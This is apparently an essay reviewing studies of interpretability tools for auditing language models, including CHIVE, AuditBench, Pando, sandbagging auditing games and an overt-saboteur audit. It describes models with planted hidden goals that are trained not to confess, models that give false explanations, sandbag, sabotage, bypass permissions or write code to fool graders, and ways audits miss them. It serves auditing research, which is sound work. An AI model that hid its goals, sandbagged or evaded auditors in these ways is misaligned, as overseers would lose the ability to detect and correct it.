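where $H$ is the share of faulty cases flagged, $F$ is the share of sound cases flagged, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve. The rounded figures give a $d'$ of about 1.12 without explanations and 1.08 with them, which is almost no change. On this simple calculation, the explanations mostly made the judges more willing to call a forecast reliable.

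A reader who has become too trusting can compensate by raising concerns on weaker evidence, but one who can no longer tell good forecasts from bad needs better information. The missed faults are equally serious in both cases. It is unknown whether human readers would respond as these two models did.

### What could an explanation add?

Researchers can partly predict whether an explanation will help before showing it to anyone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) does this with decision theory, treating an explanation as information that is valuable only if it leads to better decisions.

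Their method starts from something the person doesn't know, such as whether a hotel review is fake, a set of possible decisions, and a score $u(a,s)$ for making decision $a$ when the truth is $s$. It then calculates how well an ideal reasoner would do with some information $V$:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\mid V=v\right]\right].$$

The reasoner sees the information, works out how likely each possibility is, and makes the best decision. Its score is the average over many cases. With no information about the individual case, the reasoner's best strategy is to make the same decision every time, which gives a score of $R_\varnothing$. For the bar exam, with accuracy as the score, $R_\varnothing$ is the 94.8% from passing everyone.

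Guo and colleagues then define three values:

- The theoretic value, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is the most that anyone could gain from the details of the case, $X$. If it is small, no explanation can help much.
- The human-complementary value, $R_X - R_A$, is the part of that gain that people's own decisions, $A$, don't already capture. The explanation $Z$ directly supplies $R_{A \cup Z} - R_A$ of it.
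- The behavioral value is the difference in people's average score with and without the explanation, which requires an experiment.

When a program computes an explanation from only the case and the model's prediction, the explanation adds no information to them, so it would not help an ideal reasoner who already had both. It can help people only because they miss things in the information they already have.

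When Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two earlier experiments, they found these behavioral values:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Heat map of important words | +10 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Random highlighting | +7 |
| Judging book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
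| Judging beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people could already judge the book and beer reviews well, and most of the explanations contained almost nothing that people hadn't already used when deciding unaided. According to Guo and colleagues, a small trial without explanations would have shown this in advance.

Explanations had some of their best results in detecting fake hotel reviews, because people are poor at this task and had a lot of room to improve. But random highlighting helped almost as much as the real heat maps, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from what the explanations showed. Bansal and colleagues list an experiment on this task in which people scored 51% alone and the AI scored 87%. With a gap that large, people may have improved just by following the AI more often.

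The result about ideal reasoners doesn't fully apply to model audits. It assumes that the reasoner is trying to learn a fact about the case, and that the explanation adds no information beyond the case and the prediction. A model auditor usually wants to learn about the model itself, and two models can give the same answer to the same prompt while computing it differently. Even an ideal reasoner could therefore benefit from a display of the models' internals, which could show differences that don't appear in the transcripts.

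Guo and colleagues tried their method on a small audit of this sort. The task was to decide from a model's most important sparse-autoencoder features whether its training data had included toxic comments. The first three features held almost all the useful information, but accuracy kept rising up to five features, where it was only 4 percentage points higher than with none. A language model made the decisions in place of a person, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't measure how much the features would help a human auditor.

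### When explanations do help

The favorable results suggest that, to help, an explanation has to contain something the person would otherwise miss, in a form they can use. In the apartment experiments, a note about the odd combination of rooms did more to fix people's mistakes than the full formula. In the first stage of Bansal and colleagues' research, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers led to less over-reliance than highlighting only the evidence for the AI's answer, although it didn't improve overall accuracy. The effort needed to check an explanation also matters.

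The choice of tool can also matter. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who used charts of a model simple enough to display directly read them more accurately than people who used charts that approximated a more complex model. They also found the work less demanding and were more suspicious of the model when the charts had scrambled labels. This is some of the better evidence that clearer explanations can help people notice that something is wrong, although the two groups were looking at different models.

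### From lay participants to model auditors

Several differences should make model auditors more careful than these participants. In the review experiments, people worked for about 13 minutes and earned $3.35 on average. Their task was to answer correctly, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the AI. An auditor has days or weeks and a professional duty to find faults. Experience may also help, since the more experienced data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey were less inclined to deploy the model after seeing nonsensical charts.

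The 11 data scientists missed most of the problems despite their expertise. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which both practitioners and lay users misused interpretability tools and trusted them too much. Auditors also have less sense of what is normal than people judging apartments or beer reviews did. Anyone can see that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is strange, but few people know what an ordinary list of a language model's features looks like.

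Auditors may also receive displays that someone chose partly to inspire trust. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies, who often used interpretability to build trust between colleagues as well as trust in the model. That is a legitimate purpose inside a company, but a display that persuades managers may not suit an auditor. The bar exam study shows that a display can mislead even when every statement in it is true.

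Explanations can probably make auditors too accepting as well, but the size of the effect in lay people is a poor guide to its size in auditors. An audit team could check itself with mismatched explanations, like those Lukassen and colleagues used, by occasionally giving its members a tool's output from a different transcript without telling them which outputs are genuine. If they are just as confident with the wrong output as with the right one, their confidence isn't coming from what the tool shows.

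## How much do current interpretability tools add to the transcript?

Current interpretability tools often add little to what a capable reader can learn from the transcript. Three studies from 2026 compared AI agents that had such tools with agents that had only a model's inputs and outputs. In one, none of the tools that read activations helped. In another, tools that use a model's internals helped on some easier models and slightly hurt performance on harder ones. In the third, one family of methods raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, and the others didn't reliably improve it.

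These results are a baseline for judging over-reliance because they show how much the tools' output helped AI agents. No people used the tools in any of the three studies, and the tools might help people more or less than they helped the agents.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

A good explanation of a model's behavior should help someone predict what the model would do if the supposed cause were absent. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test around this idea in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, searches a model's ordinary responses for odd behavior that nobody planted, then edits the prompt to find out what causes it.

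In one case, a user asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. When the pipeline renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names apparently caused most of the errors.

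The researchers turned thousands of these experiments into yes-or-no questions. An AI agent read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The pipeline had already tried the edits, so the researchers knew the answers. They kept only clear cases, in which the rate had moved by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

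Some agents had only the transcript. Others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. They could read the model's internals but couldn't change them or try prompts, because doing either would have come close to running the experiment.

The scores below are the probability that an agent gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen edit that matters than to one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures come from 1,294 questions about Gemma:

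| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript-only baseline for any agent, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, when agents could make more calls or read more tokens, and after another AI model had spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool. The researchers had helped build two of the three tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

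### The missing link between cause and behavior

The agents did take the tools' output into account, and it sometimes helped. Gemma once recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the agent correctly lowered its estimate of the chance that the reminder would matter from 50% to 25%.

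In another case, the descriptions misled an agent. A user had asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", copying the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting for an unrelated function. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned generating examples of famous streamers. The agent found it plausible that Gemma had chosen xqc as such an example. It lowered its estimate from 56% to 32% that changing the default would affect the behavior. When the default was changed, the behavior disappeared.

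Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but an agent could usually see both in the transcript already. The output rarely connected the two. An AI judge examined the autoencoder descriptions for 479 edits that had changed the behavior and found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three (0.6%). Reading the descriptions for every token raised the share to only 1.2%, so poor choices of tokens don't explain the result.

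Vaguer hints were more common. The judge found at least one for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. But adding the hints to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001, so the hints mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

This is less surprising given what the tools measure. A description or a list of features indicates which concepts are present at one point in the text. But whether the word "max" caused a mistake depends on what would have happened without it, and a reading taken with the word in place may not show that. The researchers don't know whether the activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it.

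The agents also seem to have treated the absence of a cause from the tools' output as evidence that there was none. When the natural-language autoencoder led Opus to change its yes-or-no answer, the new answer was "no effect" more than 80% of the time. With the tool, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Its ability to tell the two kinds of edit apart, measured by $d'$ from signal detection theory, was about 1.26 without the tool and 1.21 with it. As with the AI judges who read explanations of electricity forecasts, the tool mainly changed how readily the agent gave one of the answers, in this case "no effect". An auditor who looks for a suspected cause in a tool's output and doesn't find it has therefore learned very little.

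### What CHIVE means for system cards

Anthropic often uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports it publishes about a new model's abilities and safety, usually to make a claim about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues give the example "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They point out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it not seen doing so as legitimate, which is a claim about cause. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive evidence and, ideally, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations.

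They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could have learned from the transcript. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much the tool added. For example, Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a description of the misreported arithmetic result from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and asked for the five most likely causes. In all 20 attempts, the first guess was that the model trusted its own calculation, which was the cause Anthropic's auditors had found with the autoencoder. For the three other cases they tried from the same research, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

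The tool may still have helped in these cases by confirming the cause, which is harder than guessing it. Guessing could also have been easier because the researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. But the test weakens the argument that these tools are valuable mainly for suggesting explanations that nobody would otherwise think of.

The researchers don't conclude that Anthropic should stop using the tools. Most behaviors in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Behavior like writing code to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation, and if a model recognizes a test without mentioning it, the transcript won't show that directly. The researchers say their results neither validate nor invalidate using the tools in such cases, but that finding no benefit on simple, checkable behaviors isn't encouraging for harder ones. That seems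 fair, although nobody knows how high a perfect reader of the activations could have scored.

### Eliciting a behavior and reading the internals

Some auditing tools elicit a behavior, meaning they get the model to display or describe it. Others read the model's internals for information that its words don't contain. An auditor can often elicit a behavior with black-box access alone, and if a better prompt would have revealed as much as a white-box tool, the auditor didn't need to look inside the model.

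In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of tool. They trained 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior by training some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behavior. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that imitates discreet answers or a stronger one that also penalizes confessions. They report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of prompts before this step and about 2% after the stronger version.

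The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess identified the planted behavior. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The agent did best with a tool that used only black-box access, succeeding 58.0% of the time. The tool gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, so the model isn't answering as an assistant. A second AI model writes many varied openings and collects the results. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the same technique was no better than chat, so much of the benefit came from the second model's help. The comparison therefore partly reflects how well each tool was set up for the agent to use, since the white-box tools had no second model writing prompts for them, though the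 researchers did filter some of their output.

The researchers tested five white-box tools. Two were sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, and a third, the logit lens, translates activations from partway through the model into the words they would produce as output. The other two used steering, which changes the activations to alter the model's answers. Their average benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the test models:

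| Behavior planted with | Training against confession | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Milder | About the same |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The best black-box tool's advantage also varied across models. It was largest on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% with the milder training. These models may simply have been continuing documents like those they were trained on. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group.

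White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. On one model with a planted skepticism toward proposals to regulate AI, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model with each of two black-box tools, so reading the internals helped but wasn't necessary.

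### From good evidence to a correct hypothesis

A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. One AuditBench model writes code that passes particular tests without solving the underlying problem. The sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming in this model, which was a strong clue. The agent followed up with generic questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for this behavior.

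The agent also misread black-box evidence. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. The agent received summaries of test conversations that described this pattern directly, but mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it the tool-to-agent gap.

They give two other reasons for it. The first is that agents often neglect useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. The second is that tools can distract agents from what they would otherwise do. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the model themselves about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries. One kind of steering, intended to make models more honest,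 led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3% as it pursued false leads.

Some of this may improve with more capable agents, because Haiku 4.5 was a fairly small model. But the much more capable CHIVE agents got no benefit from activation-reading tools, and better reasoning can't make up for information that the output doesn't contain.

### When the model won't explain itself

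Interpretability tools should be most useful when a model gives no explanation of its behavior or gives a false one. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling the explanations a model gives. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Each case listed ten attributes, and the rule depended on one to four of them.

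The researchers trained a third of the models to give only the decision, a third to add a true explanation, and a third to add a confident explanation based on the wrong attributes. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one additional source of information, and had to work out the rule. A second AI model applied the agent's rule to 90 new cases. These are the percentages of decisions it predicted correctly:

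| Added to the ten decisions | Models with no explanation | Models with a true explanation | Models with a false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

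A gradient measures how much a tiny change to part of the input would shift the model's preference between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching estimates the same kind of influence in a more refined way. When explanations were absent or false, these two methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. Circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, didn't help. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the small differences among the other tools could be noise.

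In the middle column, relevance patching added 6.4 points, but prompting the model to explain its decision added 8.8. A study that tested only relevance patching could easily have overstated the value of reading a model's internals. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and recommend comparing every white-box tool with the best an auditor could do by prompting.

They also examined why gradients did better. The importance scores from gradient methods mostly reflected whether an attribute belonged to the rule. The logit lens's scores depended mainly on which attribute it was, whether or not the model used it. An agent reading those scores could learn that the model was processing a car's color, but not whether color affected the decision. CHIVE's activation readings had a similar gap. A gradient provides some of the missing causal information because it estimates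 the effect of a small change.

### How much could a tool add?

Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on what any tool can contribute. Let $G$ be the accuracy that an ideal reader of the transcript and the model's own explanation would gain from also having the tool's output. Then

$$0 \le G \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}.$$

Here $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's decision on a new case for someone who already has everything else. The most a tool can add is the square root of half this quantity. If the output provides 0.02 nats, a unit of information, the limit is

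$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.02} = \sqrt{0.01} = 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. For comparison, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds contains about 0.69 nats, so even a small amount of new information could allow a sizable gain. This is a ceiling, and the actual gain may be much smaller.

When a tool's output adds no information, it can help only a reader who has missed something, as Guo and colleagues found for explanations. This may account for part of the gain from gradients. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that took a majority vote among many possible rules consistent with the ten decisions. With no access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, close to the gradient methods. The program had an unfair advantage because it was given the form of the rule in advance, but its score still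 shows that the ten decisions contained more information than the AI agent had extracted from them.

Gradient methods help more when the transcript is short. When the agent had only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching added about 10 points for models with absent or false explanations. It helped much more with identifying which attributes the rule used than with predicting decisions, because the agent still had to work out the exact thresholds. In many audits, knowing that a model's decision depends on whether logging is switched off would be valuable even without the full rule.

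### A tool that ranked the planted objective first

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) reports the most favorable result. Ordinary sparse autoencoders produce long lists of features, most of which describe things that any language model does. Wu and Che's method tries to remove these common features. It learns a shared set of features from four models and uses them to reconstruct the activations of a fifth. A second, smaller set of features then describes whatever the shared set couldn't reconstruct, so anything peculiar to the fifth model should stand out.

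Researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promotion of a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature in the second dictionary matched the planted objective. In further tests on one of the two models, the best matching feature ranked 12th in a standard sparse autoencoder and 9th in a dictionary trained jointly on a pair of models.

Wu and Che then suppressed the six highest-ranked features while the model was writing. The planted objective went from appearing in every answer to appearing in none, and answers to unrelated prompts didn't start to show it. This is better evidence than a feature's label alone, because it tests whether the features affect the behavior. But suppression sometimes made answers generic, so they regard it as a way to diagnose a problem rather than fix it.

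The study doesn't show that the method would reveal something that isn't apparent from a transcript. The ranking came from comparing transcripts in which the model pursued its objective with transcripts in which it didn't, and anyone who read the first group would have noticed the mousse. The method did well at locating the part of the model responsible for a behavior that was already visible. That is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether two incidents have the same cause, but Wu and Che would need a transcript-only baseline to show that the method helps auditors find the objective. The ranking comparison also covers only one model, in which someone willing to read a dozen features would have found the mousse with any of the three methods.

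### How researchers train a test model changes the result

Activation oracles and similar tools did well in earlier tests on models with planted behaviors but failed in CHIVE. Training a model intensively on one narrow behavior tends to leave traces in its activations, even when the conversation is about something else. In the secret-word tests, an auditor could succeed by looking for a concept that was active in the model but absent from the text. That strategy fails in CHIVE because the causes of the model's naturally occurring mistakes are already in the prompt.

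Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects the tools' success. They used seven methods to plant three harmless habits, such as favoring Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and the method that made a habit easiest to find often differed between models and between tools.

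The researchers also trained a second set of models to imitate the first. An AI investigator using an activation oracle identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the imitators, although the habits were about equally strong. To make another version more realistic, the researchers included the habit in the model's normal later training, where it made up less than 2.5% of the data, according to a summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*. These models were often among the hardest to read.

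Most of the tools' best results also depended on comparing the trained model with the original, but an auditor of a new commercial model may have no version known to be free of the problem. The models in this study were small and their habits trivial, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. Still, the variation in results is a good reason not to trust a tool just because it worked on one test model.

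The way test models are trained can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the Pando models had lost some of their general conversational ability and reasoned in noticeably unnatural ways. They retrained 80 of the models with a different method, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that Pando's poor result for the logit lens may partly reflect damaged test models.

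A model's most active features can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to planted behaviors. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that replacing a single word with a synonym could change many of these features, although the model's predictions sometimes changed too.

An auditor therefore can't assume that a tool's uplift on a published benchmark applies to the model under audit. A developer could provide better evidence by planting the same behavior in copies of that model in several ways, including ways that make it harder for tools to detect, and reporting the tool's result on each copy. If the tool finds the behavior only in the copies with intensive, narrow training, a clean result on the real model should be treated as weak evidence that the behavior is absent.

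## Has anyone tested human auditors who can look inside a language model?

No published experiment appears to have given some professional model auditors an interpretability tool for a language model, withheld it from others, and compared their verdicts. The controlled human studies of such tools have tested lay people. The few exercises with expert auditors involved one person or a handful of teams, and none can separate the tool's effect from that of everything else the auditors had.

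Even small studies of experts are rare, and most did not measure audit quality. *ConceptViz* (2025) tested whether 12 computer science students could use and understand a browser for sparse-autoencoder features. *PatchLens* (2026) compared what 61 non-experts learned from two teaching tools. *DECODE* (2026) reports case studies with three experts who used a system for checking automated interpretations.

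Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) came closer to an audit in *From Attribution to Action*, though with an image model. They asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to debug two known faults. Words written on a picture overrode what the picture showed, and the model linked women to lower-status jobs. Participants first saw which internal features had contributed most to a prediction, and could later weaken or strengthen those features. Seven found the first fault and all eight found the second. Everyone corrected both, in some cases without having identified the fault or the feature responsible. The study had no comparison group, and participants had already practiced on each task before they could change the features.

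### A personality chart for chatbots

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, ran a controlled study at MIT with 80 lay participants. Each participant wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot, then had ten minutes to chat with it and revise the instructions. Some of them first saw a chart predicting the chatbot's personality from the model's activations.

The researchers chose eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, which is a tendency to flatter or agree with the user. For each trait, an AI model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 40 questions. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, answered every question under every instruction, which gave 400 responses per trait. After discarding responses that didn't show the intended trait, the researchers averaged the activations on each side and subtracted one average from the other. The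 result, $\mathbf{b}$, is a direction that separates, say, empathetic responses from unempathetic ones. A chatbot's score on the trait is

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation at the last token of the participant's instructions. The score measures how far that activation extends in the trait's direction.

The researchers rescaled the scores and drew them as a sunburst, a ring of wedges that are longer for stronger traits. Each trait had two wedges, one for each extreme, such as "sycophantic" and "honest". An inner ring marked desirable traits in green, harmful ones in red and neutral ones in gray.

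The researchers checked the scores using instructions that an AI model had written to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. These figures show how well the scores track the wording of instructions, but not how well the scores predict what a chatbot does in conversation.

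All 80 participants predicted their chatbot's traits before anyone saw a chart. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 trait extremes that the researchers could analyze. People expected more empathy, honesty and humor than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy and seriousness. Even so, their predictions correlated positively with the scores on all 15 extremes.

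Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge their chatbots and need tools like this one. But the participants' disagreement with the tool is a misjudgment only if the tool is right. The researchers also acknowledge that the way they converted the ratings may have made the predictions look too extreme. And because nobody predicted the traits again after seeing the chart, we can't tell whether it made people's predictions more accurate.

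The 42 participants in the chart group then saw the sunburst, while the other 38 saw only a list of trait definitions. These were the main comparisons between them:

| Measure | Chart | No chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot after chatting (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 0.042 |
| Versions of the instructions written | 1.64 | 1.58 | 0.78 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | 0.45 |
| Achieved the desired character (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | 0.32 |

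Participants in the chart group also made chatbots with trait scores similar to the other group's, and felt no more able to predict unintended behavior (p = 0.53). But they rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

Karny and colleagues argue that the chart didn't make people overconfident, since their confidence in predicting the chatbot didn't rise. They think people trusted the system more because they could see how their instructions affected it, and that this kind of openness supports informed consent even if it gives people no more control.

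A less favorable interpretation is that the chart made people trust the chatbot more without measurably changing what they did. The displays in the bar exam study had a similar effect. In an audit, more trust without better checking would make false assurance more likely.

The evidence doesn't show which interpretation is right, partly because no chatbot had a known fault that should have lowered trust. One participant who had asked for honesty noticed that the chart didn't show it as a priority, and the chatbot then gave false information, so the chart may sometimes have given a useful warning. The evidence for the trust effect is also weak, because the chart group was already slightly more trusting before it saw the chart, and the change in trust from before to after the chat didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

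### When the display is also the answer key

The same researchers got more encouraging results from a larger study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). In it, 246 lay participants chatted with two chatbots for ten minutes each. Nobody saw a chart in the first chat. In the second, some participants again had no chart, some had a fixed sunburst chart, and some had one that updated after every message and highlighted the trait that had changed most. Participants then rated the chatbot on six traits.

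People with either chart gave ratings closer to the model's average scores than people without one did, by 0.36 standard deviations (p = 0.008). The updating chart did better than the fixed one (p = 0.037). Only the group without a chart became significantly more confident in predicting the model and more trusting of it, which doesn't fit well with the trust result in the first study. But the researchers compared each group with itself over time and don't report directly testing whether the changes in confidence differed between groups.

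A bigger problem is that participants' answers were graded against the same activation scores that the charts displayed. Anyone who watched the updating chart and roughly remembered it would do well, even if the scores were a poor guide to the chatbot's behavior. Karny and colleagues respond that participants couldn't just copy an answer, because they had to combine information from a whole conversation. That makes copying harder, but the scores might still be a poor guide to behavior.

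One participant looked at the updating chart but chose to rely on the chatbot's replies, described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The model's empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the study counted this as the largest possible miss on that trait. The activations may have revealed a coldness that didn't show in the replies, or the participant may have been right and the score wrong. A model auditor whose tool contradicts the transcript has to decide which to believe, and a study that treats the tool as correct can't measure how well people make that decision.

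The fixed chart also seems to have anchored at least one participant, who used it to guide the ratings. This person called the chatbot mildly sycophantic, almost exactly as predicted before the chat, even though the scores had pointed strongly to honesty on 10 of 13 turns. Another participant with a fixed chart noticed that the chatbot seemed much colder than the chart suggested and rated it accordingly. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common either reaction is.

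### Expert auditors, a few at a time

The closest thing to a test of expert auditors is an auditing game, in which one team prepares models and another has to work out what is wrong with them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal and gave it to four teams. Three teams found the goal, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompting and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed, but it had only black-box access and no training data, so the result doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped the others.

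In another game, the auditors did badly even though they could look inside the models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team of three or four people could tell which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their true capabilities. The team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones.

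Taylor and colleagues blame this mainly on over-reliance on transcripts and prompting, because the harmless models had odd habits that made them look suspicious. The probes correctly flagged sandbagging in one model, but the odd habits also triggered them. The auditors found the results hard to trust because they had trouble reading the probes' output, working out what a normal score looked like, and checking whether the probes worked. This is useful evidence of how a white-box tool can disappoint in practice, but the study had only one team and no comparison team working without probes, so we can't tell whether the probes helped, hurt or made no difference to the verdicts.

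Anthropic's audit of overt saboteurs in January 2026 had a much better outcome. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. An AI auditing agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and summaries. One researcher, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge all five models without knowing which was which.

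The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. The agent's overall reports had exposed only one saboteur, so an auditor who read only those reports would probably have cleared the other two. The agent's summaries of individual transcripts had usually flagged the sabotage by those two, but the overall reports left these examples out, and the two models' average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models. The researcher found most of the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores.

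The exercise is good evidence that a skilled person can add something to an automated audit. It provides no evidence about interpretability, because Treutlein and colleagues describe no tool that read the models' activations and had no second auditor working under different conditions. If anything, it shows that transcripts can be enough when a model doesn't try to hide its behavior. The auditor got every answer right from transcripts, so a tool could not have improved accuracy. One perfect score on five models is also limited evidence of skill, since flipping a coin for each model would produce the same score about once in 32 attempts.

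### Why human trials are hard

Anthropic gives three reasons why auditing games with people are hard to turn into proper experiments. An auditor who has learned the answer can't play the same game again. Auditors also differ in skill, so a tool can look useful just because the better auditors happened to have it. Finally, Anthropic calls it "near-impossible" to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result.

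The time required is another obstacle. The first phase of the sandbagging game took up to 160 expert hours and produced five verdicts, an average of up to 32 hours per verdict. At that rate, an experiment that needed 150 verdicts with a tool and 150 without would take up to 9,600 hours.

Researchers therefore often use AI agents, which can start the same case from scratch as many times as needed. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, such as by losing track of a long investigation, and that this limits what they can show about which tools would help people. Agents are also a poor way to learn whether a colorful chart or a fluent paragraph makes a person overconfident.

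### An experiment that could answer the question

The difficulties look more manageable if each case is short and each auditor sees it only once. As far as I know, nobody has carried out the design proposed below.

Professional auditors would each judge 12 language models, half of them with a planted fault and half without. The harmless models should have had similar training and some odd habits of their own, so that auditors can't succeed by flagging anything strange. Some faults should be visible to a careful reader of the transcripts, and others should leave only faint traces there. Each auditor would judge four models in each of three conditions:

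- the transcripts alone;
- the transcripts and the tool's real output for that model;
- the transcripts and scrambled output, which is the same tool's output for a different model on a similar topic.

The conditions would rotate so that, across the group, every model appears in all three, but no auditor sees the same model twice. The study could then compare each auditor's own results across conditions, which reduces the effect of differences in skill.

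The auditor would give a verdict on each model, estimate the probability that the verdict is correct, and then divide a limited number of further tests among the models. The verdicts measure accuracy, and the researchers should report missed faults and false accusations separately. How the auditor divides the tests measures skeptical action and shows whether any extra effort goes to the models that have faults.

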